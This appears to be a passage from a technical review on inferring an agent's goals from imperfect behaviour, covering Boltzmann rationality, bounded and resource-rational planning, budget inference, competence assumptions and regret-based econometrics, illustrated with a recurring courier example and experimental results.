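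To fit the model, the observer adjusts the reward until the modelled courier's averages match the real one's. If the modelled courier walks further on average, for example, the observer increases the penalty for each step. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure also finds the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, and it can't get stuck at a local optimum. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that their policy minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among policies consistent with the averages.

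Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. A method that looked for a cost function under which these flights were optimal did badly, because the demonstrations did not match the optimal flight for any cost function. The controller that Ziebart and colleagues derived from their fitted costs flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. However, they had made the demonstrations imperfect by adding random noise to a good controller's actions, which is the kind of error that suits their model.

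Maximum causal entropy is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses it to choose the least biased explanation of an expert's behaviour when many reward functions would fit that behaviour.

### Choosing β

Researchers have often set the rationality parameter β to 1 or another default value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated it by first giving people a known goal and measuring how reliably they pursued it. This avoids having to separate β from the size of the rewards, but it works only if people adopt the goal they are given and are about as careful when pursuing their own goals.

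In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The courier example shows why. If a courier with a parcel for the red door turns right by mistake, an observer who assumes β = 0.25 still gives red a probability of 0.38, while an observer who assumes β = 5 has practically ruled it out. If the courier correctly turns left, both observers favour red, though the first is less sure. Underestimating β can also do harm. When a learning system had to choose between asking people for demonstrations and asking them to compare two options, underestimating their reliability at comparisons led it to ask worse questions.

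A study with seven people supported fitting β separately for each kind of task. Participants steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the steering, where people made many errors, but made little difference for the comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

The same parameter appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes using one fixed β for all the choices as the usual practice, and proposes varying β so that a choice likely to reflect a bias counts for less.

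### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann rationality can't represent a habit with any single value of β, because it assumes that past errors don't affect the probability of the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and knows that the commuter wants the shortest route would predict route B as confidently as on the first day.

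Repeated errors mislead the observer even more, because the observer counts one misunderstanding many times. Suppose a courier wrongly believes that the red door is to the right, and turns right with each of ten parcels for it. At β = 1, the observer multiplies the odds that the parcels are for the blue door by exp(2) each time. After ten deliveries, the odds favour the wrong door by nearly 500 million to one, and more deliveries only make the observer more certain. Rust's models have a similar weakness, since they usually assume that the hidden considerations are independent from one day to the next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption restrictive and attributes it to the need to keep the computation manageable.

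Laidlaw and Dragan tested the problem on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking and delivering soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. This is strong evidence against the model as a predictor of people, because the game has a clear goal, so an unknown reward is an unlikely excuse. Their alternative applies the formula once to whole policies:

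P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it as the person acts, so after seeing a habit once, the observer considers it more likely to recur. In under three minutes of play, this model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of others playing the same layouts. It drops only the assumption that errors are independent, and still assumes that good behaviour is more likely than bad. But it is much harder to compute, so Laidlaw and Dragan had to approximate it with neural networks.

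Other biases cause similar problems. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped when simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated their chances of good outcomes. Chan and colleagues found cases in which treating a biased agent's errors as random left the observer worse off than ignoring its behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning the demonstrator's bias from data led to better inferred rewards than assuming either optimality or Boltzmann rationality.

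### Duplicated options

The formula's predictions also depend on how the observer lists the options. If a walker can pass an obstacle by one route on the left or an equally good one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Listing two more nearly identical routes on the right cuts the left route's probability to 0.25, although the walker is still choosing between left and right. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this difficulty with Luce's rule in 1960. It matters more for movement than for shopping, because a robot arm or a pedestrian can take a continuous range of slightly different paths.

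Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths)

The three interchangeable routes on the right then together get the weight of one route, and the left route keeps its probability of 0.5. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

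Bobu and colleagues tested LESS against Boltzmann rationality in an online experiment. When people saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. Based on the first result, Boltzmann rationality predicted that 23 per cent of this group would choose left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent did. LESS came much closer, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to tell whether the extra routes had a small effect or none. LESS also requires the observer to decide which features make two paths similar. When Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from twelve people, LESS's conclusions changed more than Boltzmann rationality's did when different alternative paths were sampled.

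### The optimal values inside the formula

Boltzmann rationality and LESS both change how an agent uses values to choose actions, but they don't specify where the values come from. An observer who uses Q∗ must still compute what optimal behavior would achieve after every action. Maximum causal entropy replaces Q∗ with Q_soft, but the observer must solve an equation of the same size to find Q_soft, usually once for each candidate reward.

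Using optimal values can also give wrong predictions about which mistakes are likely. In chess, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, perfect play gives every position one of these three values. A player in a winning position might turn it into a loss by leaving the queen where the opponent can simply take it, or by walking into a trap fifteen moves deep. If both do, each mistake lowers the position's value by 2, so Boltzmann rationality makes them equally likely. Strong players hardly ever leave the queen to be taken, but they quite often fall into deep traps because they can see only so far ahead.

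## The view that an agent plans with limited computation

Strong chess players fall into deep traps but rarely give away the queen. An observer can explain these mistakes by modeling the agent as searching for a good plan, much as a chess program does, but stopping before it has looked at everything. To infer the goal, the observer runs the same limited search for each candidate goal and checks which goals would lead to the actions the agent took.

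*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary agent in a maze. When a blue star and an orange star are both easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The values of the two stars haven't changed, so Boltzmann rationality makes the same prediction for both mazes. Limited search explains both choices, because the agent prefers the orange star but can't always find it.

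### The best program for a given machine

Limited search may seem to give up on optimality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), kept the idea but applied it to programs instead of actions. A perfectly rational agent takes the best available action at every moment, and no machine can do this in a setting of any complexity, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to its end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program that a particular machine can run:

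l∗ = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the expected performance of program l on machine M in the range of environments E, including the effects of any delay. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs l∗, a program that maximizes V for its machine and environments. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess.

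The best program for an agent depends heavily on the time available. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent must act within 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time three times in ten, so it is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second procedure is worth 0.25. An observer who assumed this agent was perfectly rational would see it choose the decision worth 0.5 and wrongly conclude that it did not prefer the one worth 0.7.

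Unlike Boltzmann rationality, bounded optimality also allows for errors that repeat. If the best program is deterministic, it makes the same mistake whenever it is in the same situation and the same internal state.

### The cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same principle to people and call it resource rationality. In simplified form, the best heuristic for a decision is

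h∗ = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }, over all heuristics h that the brain can run

Time and attention that a person spends on a decision can't be used for anything else. One heuristic that saves both is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon described it in the 1950s. For example, someone who is offered seven gambles and wants to win at least $5 may accept the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. Satisficing is unreliable for finding the best gamble, but it may still be the best way to choose if looking takes effort.

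A wrong turn at the junction loses the courier 2 steps. If half the parcels are for each door, a courier who always turns right without checking the map loses an average of 1 step per delivery. If checking takes more effort than one step, the resource-rational courier doesn't check. The observer then learns nothing from the turn about which door the parcel is for, however much the courier cares about delivering it.

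People don't have to solve this optimisation problem in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, though *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolution would then have to solve an intractable problem instead. Lieder and Griffiths also think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present the principle mainly as a method. A researcher states what a mental ability is for, lists the operations the mind might use and the time and effort each takes, derives the best procedure and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

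*Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to people managing a simulated farm. In each round, participants adjusted nutrients, herbicides and pesticides to move the fields toward a target state. An optimal planner would use every control and spread the adjustments roughly evenly over the rounds. A planner who can look only one round ahead makes big adjustments when the fields are far from the target and small ones when they are near it, and one with limited attention leaves some controls alone. Models with these limits predicted people's behaviour better than the optimal model did. They also beat two simple baselines, but those were easy to beat, since one never adjusted anything.

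Other evidence supports this view. The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* describes a study in which people's planning broadly resembled that of a model designed to balance reward against the amount of computation used, and resembled combinations of known heuristics less closely. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players spend more time on a move when thinking about it is worth more.

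### The courier who misses a corridor

Suppose that a courier with a parcel for the red door has a 40 per cent chance of missing the shorter route to the left, and turns right in that case. A courier with a parcel for the blue door always turns right. After a right turn, Bayes' rule gives

P(red | right) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.29

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the same answer by setting β to 0.46, but the two models differ in other predictions. After a left turn, the Boltzmann observer still gives the blue door a probability of 0.29. The observer who models the search is certain of the red door, because failing to notice the left-hand route can't cause a courier to turn left. If a wrong turn lost 10 steps instead of 2, the Boltzmann observer would expect a courier bound for the red door to turn the wrong way about 1 per cent of the time, while the other observer would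 still expect 40 per cent, provided that the larger loss didn't make the courier search harder.

The inference also depends on why the courier misses the left-hand route. Suppose the courier makes ten right turns with parcels for the same door. If the courier overlooks the route afresh each time, the probability that the parcels are for the red door falls to about 0.0001, as it does under Boltzmann rationality. If four couriers in ten have never learned that the left corridor leads to the red door, the probability stays at 0.29, because a courier who doesn't know about the corridor will turn right every time. This observer avoids the false certainty that repeated errors produce in the Boltzmann model only if it has correctly guessed why couriers go wrong.

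### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned the idea into a working method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It assumes that an agent plans as follows:

1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which is the largest number of states it will examine. In the main tests, the average budget was 38 states.
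2. The agent searches outwards from its current state. It scores each state s that it could examine next by f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of reaching s and h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining cost of reaching the goal. It picks s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it usually examines the most promising state but sometimes another.
3. When the search reaches the goal or the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it picked. This may be only part of the way to the goal.
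4. The agent follows that plan without further thought until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. It then draws a new budget and searches again.

The second step uses the Boltzmann formula again, but here the randomness affects which states the agent examines. Once it has a plan, the agent carries it out exactly.

The observer can't consider every possible plan, so SIPS uses a sample of hypotheses called particles. Each particle is a goal paired with a plan that an agent with that goal might be following. The observer begins with, for example, ten particles per goal. After each step, the observer raises the weight of the particles that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. Particles whose plans have run out get new ones from the agent's search procedure. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight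 ones. An extra step for badly mistaken agents can bring back a goal that the observer dropped too early or rework a plan from the point where it departed from the observed path. At any time, the estimated probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by its particles.

This saves computation because the observer plans only about as far ahead as the agent does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which applies Bayes' rule to Boltzmann-rational behaviour, as the observer did for the courier. Bayesian IRL needs the value of each action under every possible goal before the agent takes a step.

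The two methods differ most when an agent fails. In one maze, each key opens a single door, and an agent seeking a blue gem needs more than one key. It picks up one, ignores two others and uses its only key on the first door in the way, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. SIPS identified the blue gem as the goal when the agent turned towards that door, while Bayesian IRL favoured a red gem throughout. Under Boltzmann rationality, making a goal unreachable is one of the worst things an agent with that goal could do, so seeing it happen counts as evidence against that goal.

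Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the methods in four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger, the maze of doors, keys and gems, lettered blocks that spell one of five words, and attacks on computer servers. They gave one version of Bayesian IRL an unrealistic advantage by showing it all the agents' paths in advance, so it could focus on the states that mattered. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

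| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with paths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the maze and the server domain, where it had not finished computing its values after 250,000 updates. It could finish in the small taxi domain, where it beat SIPS. The version with advance knowledge beat SIPS in all four domains at this stage, although SIPS was ahead in three of them after the first quarter of the path. The results are therefore good evidence that planning alongside the agent saves computation, but much weaker evidence that Boltzmann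 rationality is the wrong account of the errors. The data also favoured SIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the suboptimal paths from their own model of the agent.

### Mistaken goals and slips

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with planning, such as fumbling a well-planned action or losing track of their goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the model behind SIPS. At each step, the agent has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to spell, and a small chance of taking an action it didn't plan. How long an error lasts can help to distinguish the causes. A slip is a reasonable explanation if someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, but they probably planned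 badly if they get as far as the bus stop.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people animated agents and asked which goals seemed likely. Across all the animations, the extended model matched people's answers better than Boltzmann rationality or any version of the extended model with one kind of mistake removed. Its correlation with the average answer was 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the block domain (27 people). In one animation, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacked the blocks as "paer". Both people and the model identified the intended word. Boltzmann rationality gave more probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from "paer".

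The extra detail didn't always help. When the agents in the maze made only slips, the extended model did slightly worse than Boltzmann rationality. In the block domain, other models slightly outperformed the extended model on slips and on bad plans. Boltzmann rationality matched people surprisingly well there, even when the agents planned short-sightedly. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because the bad plans were so brief that the agents had to undo only one or two moves, which random error can explain.

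A model can match people's guesses about an agent's goal and still get the goal wrong, because observers have limited computation too. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 adults what a simulated agent planned to build with the parts it was collecting. The adults' answers correlated more strongly with a model biased towards plans that are easy to predict (0.916) than with a model that considered all the agent's possible plans (0.765). The model that considered all plans fitted the answers worst when the agent still had many ways to finish.

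### Inferring the budget

SIPS draws budgets from a distribution that the observer chooses. Jacob and colleagues instead infer the budgets from behaviour, together with the reward. Their latent inference budget model averages over the budgets an agent might be using:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) P(a | s, R, b)

Here b is a budget, P(b) is how often the agent uses it, and the last term is the probability of action a if the agent pursues reward R with budget b. The observer adjusts R and P(b) together to make the observed actions as probable as possible. Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so one run is enough for all budgets up to 20.

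Jacob and colleagues simulated agents in a maze with five exits that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their method inferred these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The agents followed the same model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method can infer goals and budgets together when the assumed algorithm is right.

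With real people, the gains were tiny or absent. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for the Boltzmann version. With rounds of the game grouped by difficulty, it did worse, at 82.7 against 83.5 per cent. In chess, with players grouped by rating, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 per cent for a rival model that varied the style of the search instead of its length.

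Despite these scores, the budgets varied in ways that made sense. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the colour game, the weakest pairs seemed to do no reasoning about the listener. An adviser could use this information even if it barely improves predictions of the next move, because a player who runs out of time needs different help from one who never looks ahead.

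### Budgets in language models

Language models that reason in writing leave a record of their search, which people rarely do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs from these records the moves and replies that a model considered in a game, then tests how well they predict the move it made. One predictor uses the whole tree and works back from the deepest positions. Another, called myopic, uses only the positions immediately after each possible first move. As the title indicates, the models' choices were myopic. A model can therefore plan less far ahead than its long written search suggests.

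Some evidence suggests that language models adjust their effort to the problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave four models released in 2024 and 2025 a table of trials and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked one pair at a time. With more variables, they tended to go through the trials and eliminate pairs, which requires keeping track of more but can reduce the possibilities quickly. They used elimination less for logical rules under which each trial rules out fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any training penalty for computation. That reading is generous, because they argued from the structure of the task that the models had switched to the strategy that needed less computation, without measuring how much each strategy used. Their best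 statistical model also explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy.

An agent can also do a task well without being good at predicting how much of its budget the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents estimate, at each step of a task, how much of their budget the rest would take. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at making these estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35.

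Other researchers measure how deeply a model reasons about other players. In a well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who don't think about the others average about 50, so a player who reasons one level deep picks 33, and a player who expects that picks 22. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models reason at deeper levels and that a model keeps to one level throughout a repeated game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that many games can't reveal depth beyond a certain point, and it introduces games in which different depths lead to different choices. Inferring a computation budget also requires tasks like these, because an observer can't distinguish two budgets that lead to the same actions.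 In all this work on language models, the researchers set the task themselves, so it tests whether they can infer a model's limits when they already know its goal.

### Guessing the right algorithm

The main objection to modelling limited computation is that the observer must know how the agent computes. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* mentions several ways of cutting a search short, such as abandoning a branch as soon as one step looks unpromising, following a few routes to the end, or following many routes to a fixed depth. These methods lead to different mistakes. At the courier's junction, the nearest door is three steps away in either direction. A courier who looks two steps ahead sees neither door and has to guess, but one who looks three steps ahead never goes wrong.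 A courier who follows only one route to the end may miss the better turn one day and find it the next.

Resource rationality narrows the choice by admitting only the procedure that is best under the assumed penalties for computation. But the researcher chooses the penalties, and may revise them when the predictions fail. With enough freedom to revise them, the researcher could make almost any behaviour count as resource-rational, just as any policy is optimal for some reward function. A limit and a goal can also explain the same behaviour. Someone who never goes to the orange star may dislike it or may be unable to find it. To tell which, the observer needs to see the agent in situations of varying difficulty. For the courier, putting up a sign to the left-hand corridor and seeing whether the turns change might be enough.

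Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have some evidence that a rough guess at an agent's planning algorithm is good enough for inferring its goal. They ran SIPS on paths from five people, whose planning it could only approximate. After three-quarters of the path, it ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the block domain. For simulated agents that planned exactly as SIPS assumes, the figures were 73 per cent in the maze and 87 per cent in the block domain. Changing how randomly the simulated agents searched made little difference. The worst result, 43 per cent, came from agents in the block domain that used a much cruder estimate of the distance to the goal than SIPS assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this partly to how erratically such agents behave.

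The case for letting the budget vary is strongest in Jacob and colleagues' maze. A model that inferred the budget predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model with the budget fixed at 20. Assuming the wrong budget can therefore be worse than treating every mistake as random. In human chess, where the search algorithm was only an approximation, inferring the budget instead of fixing it added about half a percentage point.

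Flexible budgets seem to make up for not knowing how long an agent thinks, but there is much less evidence that they make up for not knowing its planning method. An observer could try to learn the method from data, but that usually requires examples in which the goal is already known. Chess players and maze-solvers are favourable cases because researchers have studied both for decades and have good search algorithms to start from. With an unfamiliar AI system, the observer may know only how well it tends to perform.

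## The view that an agent need only be assumed competent

An observer who knows only how well an agent tends to perform can still learn something about its goal. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how far the agent's behaviour would fall short of the best, and discards the goal if the shortfall is implausibly large given the agent's record. The observer doesn't need to know whether the agent slips at random, stops searching too early or misunderstands its environment, as long as these errors don't worsen its performance too much.

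This view descends from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people take the first option they find that meets their requirements. If someone rents the fourth of twenty flats on a list without seeing the rest, we can infer that it met their requirements, but not that they would have preferred it to the other sixteen. Simon was describing how people choose, whereas the competence assumption is only that an agent does well enough to meet some threshold, however it chooses. It therefore also covers agents that examine every option and agents that never compare options.

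The courier's right turn at the junction has a loss of 0 if the parcel is for the blue door and 2 if it is for the red door. An observer who allows a loss of up to 2 keeps both doors as candidates, while one who allows a loss of up to 1 keeps only the blue door. This gives a list of possible goals without probabilities. If both doors remain, an observer who started with even odds has no reason to change them, because the assumption doesn't make a right turn more likely for one door than for the other.

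Assuming only competence makes the observer much harder to mislead with repeated errors. If the courier turns right with every parcel for the same door, the average loss is 2 per delivery if that door is red, however many parcels there are. An observer who allows a loss of 2 therefore never rules out either door, whereas a Boltzmann observer grows ever more certain of blue. This caution helps if the courier has misunderstood the building, but otherwise it wastes a lot of good evidence. The competence assumption also tolerates occasional slips. If nine turns in ten are to the right, the average loss is 0.2 for blue and 1.8 for red, so an allowance of 1 rules out only red, whereas strict optimality rules out both doors.

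### Competent compared with what?

The simplest standard of competence puts a limit on regret:

J(π∗) − J(π) ≤ ε

Richens and colleagues use a ratio instead, and require the agent to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best policy. A ratio gives similar answers for the courier's returns. Turning right with a parcel for the red door earns 5 out of 7, or 71 per cent, so a δ of 0.2 rules out red but a δ of 0.3 does not. The two standards differ in how they change with the payments. Doubling every payment and cost doubles the loss but doesn't change the ratio. Adding 10 to the payment for each delivery raises the ratio to 15/17, or 88 per cent, while the loss stays the same. An observer therefore needs a fixed unit of reward to set ε and a fixed zero to set δ. Probabilities of success have a natural zero, so the ratio suits tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

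Both standards measure the agent against the best policy, which the observer may be unable to find, and for some problems even getting close to the best may be intractable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, measures the agent against chance:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent)

Suppose a building has ten junctions with two turns at each, and every wrong turn adds the same number of steps. There are 1,024 possible tables of turns. If a courier makes the better turn at all ten junctions, only the courier's own table does that well, so g is 10. If the courier makes one wrong turn, 11 tables do at least as well, and g drops to about 6.5. (Kosoy gives simple policies more weight, while this example weights all tables equally.) An observer can estimate g by sampling policies, without knowing the best one, but would need an enormous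 sample for a very capable agent.

Kosoy also subtracts the complexity of the goal from the score, which deals with Shah's recipe for making any behaviour optimal. A goal that lists ten turns takes ten yes-or-no answers to specify, so its score falls from 10 to 0. Specifying one door out of 16 takes four answers, so if the goal of reaching that door explains all ten turns, its score is 6.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, compared the agent with its observer. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program this way. If the program makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the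 move is better than it looks, because the program won't make a mistake that the player could recognise.

Assuming that an agent is efficient mainly helps predict what it won't do. Suppose someone claims that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would adopt plan X, but you can see that plan Y would make more. If the AI is efficient relative to you, it won't adopt X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden advantage. It may not adopt Y either, since it may have found a plan better than both. According to Arbital, corporations are not efficient in this sense. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a bad choice.

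At the courier's junction, efficiency is no weaker an assumption than optimality, because anyone with a map can see which turn is better. The two assumptions differ only when the observer can't work out the best policy. One commenter on the entry objected that most concerns about advanced AI don't depend on this threshold, since a system can be dangerous or valuable when it is smarter than people in only some ways. A reply on the same page concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument requires.

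### Inferring values from auction bids

Economists usually infer what bidders want by assuming that each bidder responds as well as possible to the others, a state known as Nash equilibrium. That is hard to believe of advertisers on a search engine, who face a new auction with every search and changing rivals, and who must learn how to bid as they go. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced equilibrium with low regret in hindsight. Over T auctions, an advertiser's average gain must come within ε of what any single fixed bid b′ would have earned:

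(1/T) Σₜ U(bₜ) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ U(b′) − ε, for every b′

Regret in hindsight is a lower standard than regret against the best policy. Suppose a courier delivers to both doors equally often and always turns right without reading the labels. The courier averages 6 per delivery. Always turning left would also have averaged 6, so the courier has no regret in hindsight, even though reading the labels would have earned 7. The lower standard makes sense in auctions where advertisers must bid before they know what their rivals will do. Several simple learning algorithms also guarantee that regret in hindsight shrinks over time, so Nekipelov and colleagues don't need to know which one an advertiser uses.

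A simplified auction shows how the inference works. An advertiser bids $4 for a click in each of ten auctions. Its only rival bids $2 in five of them and $6 in the other five, and the winner pays the loser's bid. The advertiser buys five clicks at $2 each. If a click is worth v to the advertiser, its average gain per auction is (v − 2)/2. Bidding $7 every time would have changed this average by (v − 6)/2, and staying out would have changed it by (2 − v)/2. If no regret is allowed, v must lie between $2 and $6, but allowing an average regret of 50 cents per auction widens the range to between $1 and $7.

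Nekipelov and colleagues call all such pairs of ε and v the rationalizable set. They prove that the set is convex for the auctions that search engines run, which makes it easy to compute. They also prove that the estimated set converges to the true one almost as fast as equilibrium-based estimates converge to a bidder's value, so the weaker assumption needs only slightly more data. Extra data locates the edges of the set more precisely, but it can't narrow the range of values that are consistent with low regret.

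Nekipelov and colleagues found in records of Microsoft's search auctions that advertisers typically bid well below what a click was worth to them, commonly by as much as 40 per cent. Regret was close to zero for some of each advertiser's listings, as equilibrium would predict, but for a larger share it was spread out far from zero, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. Assuming equilibrium throughout would therefore have been wrong for most of the listings. However, nobody knows what the clicks were worth to these advertisers, so the records can't confirm the estimated values.

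To get a single estimate, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) picks the value that gives the bidder the least regret. This value was unique for 119 of 120 bidders, but it can be wrong if a bidder learns slowly. Suppose the advertiser in the example bid only $1 in the first two cheap auctions, and so missed two clicks before settling on $4. Its regret is now zero only if a click is worth exactly $2, because then the missed clicks were worth no more than their price. If a click is worth $6, the average regret is 80 cents. Choosing the value with the least regret would make a slow learner look like an advertiser that gains nothing from its clicks. The example is extreme because it has only two prices. An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping the whole set of pairs.

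*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents that choose among several options and have a separate value for each. One can use the results to forecast an advertiser's next bid by treating each possible bid as an option.

### Combining imperfect demonstrators

If a single agent's loss bound leaves too many candidate goals, the observer can watch several agents that share a goal. For example, two couriers work in a building with an east and a west wing, each with a junction like the original one. All parcels for a wing go to the same door, and each courier makes one delivery to each wing every day. The observer wants to know the correct door in each wing, so there are four candidate goals. Courier A always turns right in the east wing but turns either way equally often in the west wing. Courier B does the same with the wings swapped.

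| Goal (east, west) | A's average loss per day | B's average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, red | 1 | 3 |
| Red, blue | 3 | 1 |
| Red, red | 3 | 3 |

Neither courier is optimal for any of the four goals. If the observer knows that neither loses more than 1 a day on average, A's behaviour is consistent only with the two goals that have blue in the east, and B's only with the two that have blue in the west. The only goal consistent with both couriers' behaviour is the one with blue in both wings.

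Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Earlier work had shown that imperfect demonstrators can narrow the feasible reward set left by an optimal one, and Kim and colleagues do without the optimal one. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ on its loss. The observer records dₖ(s, a), the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. A reward function r is feasible if there is a list of state values v that satisfies

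r(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ r(s, a) = 1

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ, for every k

The first line fixes the scale of the rewards. Without it, an observer could satisfy any bound by shrinking the rewards towards zero. The second line makes each v(s) at least as large as the best expected return from that state. In the third line, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first sum is therefore at least the best policy's expected return, and the second is demonstrator k's expected return. Their difference must not exceed the demonstrator's bound. Everything is linear in r and v, so standard software can search the solutions efficiently.

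Each new demonstrator adds a constraint of the third kind, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the set contains a reward under which the new demonstrator's loss would exceed its bound. This is most likely when the new demonstrator has a tight bound and spends a lot of time in places the others never visit.

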